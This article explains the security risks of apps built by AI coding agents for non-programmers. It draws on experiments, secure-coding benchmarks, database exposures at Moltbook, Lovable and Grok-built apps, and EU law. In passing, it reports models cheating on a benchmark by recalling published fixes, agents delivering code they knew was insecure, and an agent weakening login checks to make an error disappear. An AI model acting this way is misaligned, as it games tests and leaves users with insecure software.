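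The detailed technical request did much worse than the short one. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that technical instructions made them follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. This advice is consistent with the experiments in which a full specification helped agents build the right thing, because a requirement such as "patients can see only their own appointments" describes a result and lets the agent choose a safe way to achieve it. A manager who copies a technical plan from a website or another chatbot may also be dictating the method, including its mistakes.

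The 70 tasks support some of these comparisons better than others. If all 210 baseline runs were independent, the margin of error on 25.7% would be about 6 percentage points. If repeat runs of a task added no information, only the 70 tasks would count, and the margin would be about 10 points. Comparing conditions on the same tasks makes the differences somewhat more precise. Under any reasonable assumption about the repeats, the top two rows and the bottom two differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. With the requests for tidy code and for a self-review, only six and four fewer runs had faults, so these requests may have done nothing. The strongest model did no better than the middle one (they differed by one run), but the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

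The experiment used only tasks on which an agent had already failed, which excludes simple requests such as changing the colour of a button, so 25.7% is not the chance that an average request produces a vulnerability. The mix of failure modes also differs from the audit's, but weighting them by their shares in the audit gives almost the same baseline, about 25%.

The researchers checked only for the vulnerability they had chosen, so an agent that avoided it may have added a different one. Three identical runs also did not all end the same way in 22% of the combinations of task and condition. Asking again for the same feature could therefore fix a vulnerability or bring one back by chance.

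### A paragraph of security requirements

A larger experiment counted all the problems that automatic scanners could find. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once from the specification alone and once with a fixed paragraph added. That paragraph told the agent, among other things, to protect passwords, check all input, keep secrets out of the code and let users act only on their own records.

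Across the 400 applications, the paragraph reduced the number of scanner findings by about a third, and it worked equally well with both agents. A user could paste it into a request without understanding it. However, a scanner finding may not be a real vulnerability. Scanners also mostly look for known patterns and cannot check which patient should see which appointment, so the result is probably weak evidence about broken access control.

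As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of ready-made packages that the applications used, partly because agents added login systems to applications that had no users. Packages have vulnerabilities of their own, and the applications built with the paragraph had more high-severity findings in total, even though the number in the agent's own code fell by nearly half. The owner also has to keep all these packages up to date, and the manager may not know that she has to do this.

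Earlier attempts were less successful. Zhao and colleagues tested security guidance with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. When they told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share reached 14.5%, but the share with working code fell from 57% to 50%, apparently because the agent focused on security at the expense of the feature.

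Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The baseline used by Zhao and colleagues already included a general reminder about security, which left less room for improvement. Their tasks also involved large existing programs rather than new ones, and their models were older. Andročec cites a benchmark in which a general reminder helped models that reason before answering but not others. The newer results are more relevant to somebody about to start a new application with a current agent.

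### Packages that do not exist

Models also sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published, as Jha and colleagues note from earlier research. This usually does little harm because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name. If an attacker has registered the name the model invents, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the manager's computer or in her application.

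Recent data on how often current agents invent package names is hard to find. Deng and colleagues traced 1.1% of vulnerabilities to invented details, but that figure covers imaginary functions and other false assumptions that survived in finished applications. It does not measure how often agents suggest nonexistent packages. An agent that can check whether a package exists should invent fewer names than a chatbot working from memory, but a package that exists can still be unsafe.

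### Scores on secure-coding benchmarks

Benchmarks can compare models, which the audit can't do. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, contains 186 tasks from open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a vulnerability and somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. One set of tests then checked whether the code worked, and another checked whether it was secure. The best combination of agent and model in the original study produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

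Endor Labs, which sells security products, runs an extended version with newer models. The first row below comes from its leaderboard, and the others come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Agent and model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
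| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Haynes's counts imply 179 tasks, while Endor Labs first tested Claude Fable 5 on 200. In June 2026, Endor Labs also revised some scores after finding scoring errors and cases where models had cheated, for instance by recalling a published fix instead of working one out.

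But independent researchers get similar results. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent writes a single function in one task, a whole file in another and a larger part of the program in a third. Hidden security tests then attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. Six leading models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. It achieved this at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. In *SecureVibeBench* (2026), which has 105 tasks in C and C++, the best agent produced working and secure code for 23.8%.

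These scores look much worse than those in the replay experiment, where the baseline agent avoided the known vulnerability about three times in four. The tasks explain much of the difference. Many of the benchmark's vulnerabilities come from large, established programs, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones. A booking site has simpler faults, such as failing to check who is making a request.

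The benchmarks show that working code is poor evidence of secure code, even from the strongest models tested. They don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Every task in SusVibes is one where a human programmer first wrote insecure code, so the original programmers would have scored zero on the security tests.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

Evidence supports the view that this problem is temporary. On the Endor Labs tests, Claude Code's score for working and secure code rose from 10.6% in March 2026 to 37.4% in September. In the replay experiment, the rate at which vulnerabilities returned was 39.5% with the weakest model and 25.7% with the middle one. Newer models have appeared since, and there is no reason to think the scores have stopped rising.

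The share of working code that is also secure is almost the same for the three strongest models in the table, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 mainly because more of its code worked. Haynes notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models have almost the same share, and suspects that the limit comes from the problem rather than from any one model. Three models are too few to establish a plateau, but a user can't assume that security improves as fast as models' other abilities. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar lag between two generations of Google's Gemini. With one agent, the newer model solved twice as many tasks, but on tasks that both models could solve, its code was only 1.3 times as likely to be secure.

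Agents are becoming very good at finding vulnerabilities, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that this ability is separate from the ability to avoid writing them. This fits the runs in which an agent noticed a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. If agents already recognize the risks, more knowledge will not help much, and the harness has to make them act on what they know. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing, instead of just producing a warning.

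The software that runs a model, called the harness, can matter as much as a new model. Compagna (2026) found in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% for working and secure code in the Cursor code editor, compared with 19% in Claude Code. A user who cannot read code is unlikely to know that this difference exists or which product scores higher.

An application also needs many security decisions to be right. If the booking site involves ten tasks like those in the replay experiment, and each goes wrong independently at the baseline rate of 25.7%, the chance that all ten are free of the expected vulnerability is about 5%. With the "ready for production" request, it is about 31%. For a 90% chance, the agent would have to get each task right about 99% of the time. The tasks in the experiment were harder than average, so the real odds are probably better, but halving a model's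 error rate can still leave most applications with at least one vulnerability.

Some of the missing rules are not technical. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. An agent with a better model will make the server check who is requesting a record, but it can't infer from "a website where patients can book appointments online" whether the receptionist may read what patients write about their pain, or whether a parent may see a teenager's appointments. The agent could deny access until somebody decides, or it could ask the manager, who can answer these security questions.

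## Deciding whether to put the application online

A missing check on who may see which appointment harms nobody while the booking site is a test copy with invented patients. Once the manager publishes the site, strangers can send the server anything they like, and the database fills with real patients' information. The manager can recover a deleted table by restoring a saved version, but has no way to take back patient records that somebody has copied.

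### What could be lost

The security company Kaspersky gives advice to builders without technical training in Kaspersky's *How to mitigate vibe-coding risks*. It says the main risks arise when outsiders can reach an application over a network, when it handles valuable data, or when it runs on computers that would be useful to attackers. A site with three fixed pages is therefore much safer than a loyalty scheme connected to an online shop. The same reasoning gives a rough scale for the clinic:

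| Application | Example at the clinic | Who might reach it | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool | A program on the manager's computer that prints exercise sheets | The manager | Her own files and time |
| Internal tool | A staff rota that physiotherapists open from home | Staff, and strangers if the access setting is wrong | Staff details and passwords |
| Public site without personal data | A page with opening hours and prices | Everyone | The clinic's reputation, if somebody alters the page |
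| Site holding health or payment data | The booking site | Everyone, by design | Patients' privacy, which no backup can restore |

The booking site belongs in the last row even though it takes no payments, because it links names and phone numbers to health complaints. Removing the line about what hurts would reduce the harm from a leak, but the remaining data would probably still be sensitive. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the details customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy count as health data, and a booking with a physiotherapist reveals about as much.

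Owners can easily misjudge how exposed an internal tool is, because they built it for a few colleagues and don't expect anyone else to find it. Researchers found many such tools open to the public in 2026.

### Databases that anyone could read

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Its founder said he had not written "a single line of code" for it, but he also said he had a vision for its technical architecture, so he may not have been a beginner. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a security company, found on 31 January 2026 that anyone could read and change Moltbook's production database. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for other companies' services. An attacker with the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site. The cause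 was missing row-level security, which Palmer had also found in Lovable-built sites in 2025. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently.

Moltbook's team made its first repair 83 minutes after Wiz reported the fault, but that repair protected only three tables. Strangers could still edit posts, and Wiz then found more open tables. Closing everything took four repairs and nearly three hours, and specialists tested after each repair. A manager who asked her agent to "secure the database" would see a working site after the first repair and might reasonably stop there.

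Two larger searches suggest that open databases are common. UpGuard, another security company, checked about 300,000 websites that use the database service Supabase, whether or not AI had built them. In September 2026 it reported 16,326 databases (about 5% of the sites) with tables that anyone could read, according to *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, which sells security scans. Antipov also reported a total above 16,000. Of the open databases, 9,104 held personal data. UpGuard looked in each database only for a table called "users", so it would have missed an open table called "appointments".

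The other search covered only Lovable. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt, which published its story on 3 November. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase. In 24,664 of these, the first page sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in. This can be harmless, for example when a shop shows its prices. In 7,403 projects the entries included email addresses, although some were public contact addresses or test data.

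Some of the leaks were serious. One collection had more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and a forum exposed over 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. Crissy Field sells security audits, and its sample doesn't represent all Lovable applications. But its researchers did not download whole databases, so the exposed collections may be larger than these figures. Lovable called the problem industry-wide.

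### Applications open to the wrong people

An application with faultless code can still expose data if its owner publishes it to everyone. In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. WIRED's account, as relayed in PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, was instead that more than 5,000 applications had essentially no security and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, quoting WIRED, puts that share at about 40%. By either account, around 1% or less of the items RedAccess found exposed sensitive data.

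Axios confirmed several of the exposed applications RedAccess reported, including an internal one listing a health company's clinical trials. RedAccess also reported a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. It blamed some of the exposures on products that made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, said RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Wix added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Replit's chief executive said that public applications are supposed to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. Some of the exposed applications went offline after RedAccess notified the companies.

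In November, the security company Claroc examined applications that people had made with the app builder in Grok, an AI assistant. It found 37,571 of them online, and 35,578 opened without a sign-in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Most were games, calculators and the like, but about one in ten contained internal business or personal data. Claroc rated the material in roughly 2% as high or critical severity. One application displayed a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient, and another, a contractor's timesheet, had every employee's password in its code.

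Owners had to choose to publish, but in the paid account that Claroc tested, the next screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. A stranger can find the application without receiving the link, because a visitor's computer has to look up the application's address in the internet's public directory, and some services keep searchable records of these lookups. Many people still treat such a link as a secret, especially when it consists of four random words.

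Even staff at the social network X and at SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, made this mistake. They had built 24 of the open applications, including a confidential plan for a new sales employee. SpaceXSI took those 24 down, but *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) found no report by 12 November that the company had changed the default for everyone or secured the other applications. The makers of Muse, another AI product, had responded to a similar flaw in October by switching off sharing altogether.

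### Default settings and checks before publication

Several companies have changed their defaults or added checks, but these protect against different mistakes.

| Product | Default or check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's app builder | "Anyone with the link" already selected in the account that Claroc tested | Access by strangers, unless the owner changes the setting |
| ChatGPT's app builder | "Only me" until the owner chooses otherwise | Who may see which records after the owner shares the application |
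| Lovable | An automatic quick scan at publication, which looks for missing access rules among other things | Faults that need the deep scan, which the owner has to start |
| Supabase | Since 30 October 2026, no outside access to new tables by default | Older tables, and new ones that somebody opens |
| Apple's App Store | A review by software and people, usually within 24 to 48 hours | The server and database behind the application |

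The last row comes from heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*, which reports that Apple apparently checks applications mainly for malware and breaches of its own rules. An owner shouldn't take an application's acceptance into the store as approval of how it protects data.

No independent study appears to have tested several app builders' scans on the same faulty applications, so the share of faults they catch is unknown. The Crissy Field analysis provides only indirect evidence. It found Lovable sites still exposing data in an archive that runs to September 2026, but some owners may have published before the current scan existed or ignored its warnings. Lovable says its scans can't guarantee complete security.

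Claroc tested what protection Grok adds without being asked. Its researchers requested two applications, filled them with made-up data and published both with the default setting. The first was a contact list. Grok gave it a database but no sign-in, so a visitor could add entries for everyone to see. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four, and Grok added buttons for signing in with a Google or X account. But the code added each new person to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so the check always succeeded. Someone with an uninvited account could read every customer's record, edit one and delete another.

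A scan that only checked whether the second application had a sign-in would have passed it, and so would most owners. Owners could have found the fault by following published advice. Popular AI recommends opening the application in a private browser window while signed out, and KIberblick recommends trying it with an account that should have no rights. Each check takes a few minutes and requires no programming, and together they would have exposed the faults in both test applications.

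These checks, and a default of "Only me", help least with the booking site. Patients need to open the page, so the manager must make it public. Its safety then depends on whether the server gives each patient only their own records, which she can't judge from the page. Abbi Labs offers to test whether a site's public key can read its tables, which would have detected Moltbook's fault. But such a scan has only a stranger's access, so it would probably miss a fault that only a logged-in patient could exploit.

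### Advice from national cybersecurity agencies

National agencies have mostly addressed the companies that make software and the professionals who use it. In 2023, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, asked manufacturers to make the secure configuration the default. It also asked them to replace "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safe, with guides to loosening the settings that list the risks of each change. Grok's publishing screen did the opposite, making the application public unless the owner changed the setting.

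The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, issued joint advice on AI coding assistants in 2024. They warned that the tools do not replace experienced developers and said developers should check the code the tools produce. This is sound advice for a company with developers, but the clinic manager can't follow it on her own.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been more hopeful. Its head, Richard Horne, told a conference in 2026 that vibe coding could make software more secure if safeguards were part of it from the start, according to SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real*. In the same article, Fay Sears, head of information security at the health software company Semble, asks vibe coding companies to show users prompts and cautions. A warning on the publishing screen would at least reach the manager, who is unlikely to read an agency's guidance, but whether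 she could act on it would depend on the instructions in it.

### Upkeep

People often finish an application quickly and then leave it alone, as many owners did in the collection that Deng and colleagues studied. But an unchanged application can still become less safe, because researchers and attackers keep finding vulnerabilities in the ready-made packages it uses. Kaspersky recommends regularly rebuilding the application with the latest package versions, even when its own code stays the same, and testing each new version on a copy first.

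It also recommends repeating the security checks after every update, change of hosting company or other major change. This is a lot to ask of the clinic manager, who would need to set aside time for it as long as the site exists. She could ask her coding agent to do the updates, but each one may break something, so she would have to check the application again every time.

Closing Moltbook's database did not make the exposed keys safe, because somebody might already have copied them. The owner of an exposed key has to create a new one, put it into the application and cancel the old one. If the clinic's key for sending text messages leaked, anyone who had copied it could still use it after it was deleted from the booking page. Kaspersky warns that keys written directly into the code are hard to replace after a breach, and advises storing them in separate hidden settings. It also advises turning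 on two-factor authentication for all accounts connected with the project, so that logging in requires a second proof of identity.

An owner may not notice a leak. According to Handelsblatt, data thieves could have exploited the weaknesses in Lovable-built applications for at least a year. Outsiders discovered all the exposures described above, and they could help only if they reached somebody responsible. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer through a private message on X. Researchers who find thousands of open sites at once are less likely to write to each owner, so a small clinic might never hear from them.

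Taking a site down is the quickest way to stop a leak, but removing the page may not be enough. If the manager unpublishes the page but leaves a Supabase database running without access rules, anybody who saved the public key can still read the appointments. She also has to close the database, or delete it after saving any records the clinic needs. Abandoned prototypes can leak data in the same way, and KIberblick advises teams to start by listing every application they have published and the personal data each one stores.

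### Legal duties in the European Union

If the clinic is in the EU, three laws matter most. None exempts a business merely because it is small or because AI wrote the code.

| Law | When it applies | The clinic | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Since May 2018 | Responsible for patients' data | Usually handles the data on the clinic's behalf |
| Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | Probably liable as a manufacturer for certain kinds of harm | Possibly liable if its component was defective |
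| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Probably not covered for an ordinary website | Covered for software that customers install |

The data-protection regulation affects the manager most directly. The clinic decides which data to collect and why, so it must protect them appropriately, and health data are subject to stricter conditions. If outsiders could read patients' records, she may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, as KIberblick points out. She also has to tell the patients if the risk to them is high. A platform that stores the data for her must also keep them secure and inform her without undue delay of any breach it discovers. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, which would cover a family's holiday planner but not a clinic.

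The new liability directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can be someone who has a product made and presents it under their own name, which seems to describe the manager. But the directive covers only injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, so a leak alone does not qualify. The directive might apply if the site gave a patient the wrong exercises and he hurt himself.

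A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. An app-builder platform can be liable for a defective component, but courts have yet to decide whether code that a customer's agent wrote on request is the platform's component or the customer's own work. Liability will also depend on the national laws that put the directive into effect.

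The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products and requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. It generally does not cover websites that are not part of such a product. If the manager offered patients an app to install on their phones, the act would probably cover it, even if the app were free. The act also exempts open-source software outside any commercial activity. Very small and small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report. The act covers coding agents that customers install, but mostly not app builders that run only in a browser. It does not make a platform responsible for everything its customers build.

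### Who should be responsible

Lovable tells users in its documentation that they must make sure their application meets the security needs of its purpose, and it gave a similar reason in 2025 for disputing CVE-2025-48757. A serious argument for this position is that only the owner knows whether a list of names is a public directory or a confidential record. Wix's reply to RedAccess shows how an outsider can mistake one for the other. If owners who can't judge the risk kept their applications as prototypes with invented data, a fault would expose no real person's data, and the precaution would cost nothing and need no new law.

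App builders don't market their products mainly for prototypes, and most of Lovable's users hope to earn money from what they make. People also turn prototypes into working tools without deciding to, by adding real data a little at a time. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that he doubted anyone could "educate the whole world around security", and mentioned that his mother builds applications with Lovable. The 24 open applications from X and SpaceXSI support his doubt, because the people who made them knew the industry and still left them open.

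One argument for making platforms responsible is that a single company can change a default for millions of users, most of whom will keep it. If Grok had defaulted to "Only you", as ChatGPT's builder did, each of those 35,578 applications would have stayed closed until its owner chose to open it. People publishing a game would have needed one more click. Requiring such defaults would also stop platforms from gaining customers by making publication easier and less safe. This is probably the least burdensome way to protect internal tools.

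Safe defaults would do less for applications that have to be public. A platform can require access rules, but only the owner can decide what they should allow. An agent may also weaken a safe default later to make an error disappear, as Deng and colleagues found with login checks in their audit. Supabase's new setting also leaves existing tables unchanged.

Professional approval addresses the faults that defaults can't prevent. A specialist can ask the manager who should see which data, then check whether the server's rules match her answer. Crissy Field recommends reviewing access rights and the separation between accounts before customer data enters an application, and again after major changes. It sells such reviews, but its advice fits the evidence that users can't detect these faults on the screen. In many countries, owners of lifts and gas boilers, which can also hurt strangers, already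 accept inspections.

The main obstacle to a general duty to review applications is the number of them. If only 1% of Lovable's 1.2 million new projects a week held other people's data, 12,000 would need a review every week, and many would need another after the next change. Professionals also make bad decisions about releases. SC Media UK cites research by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of firms admitted that they sometimes or frequently release code they know to be vulnerable. The duty would therefore need to define narrowly which applications it covers, or it would become a formality.

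The clinic's choice is easier to settle than the general dispute. Safe defaults would protect the staff rota, and the page with opening hours needs little more than a quick check. The booking site has to be open to strangers while keeping each patient's health complaints hidden from the others, and no published default or automatic scan has been shown to guarantee that separation. Unless somebody with security experience has examined how the site keeps those records separate, the manager has good reason to use only invented patients on it and keep taking bookings by phone.
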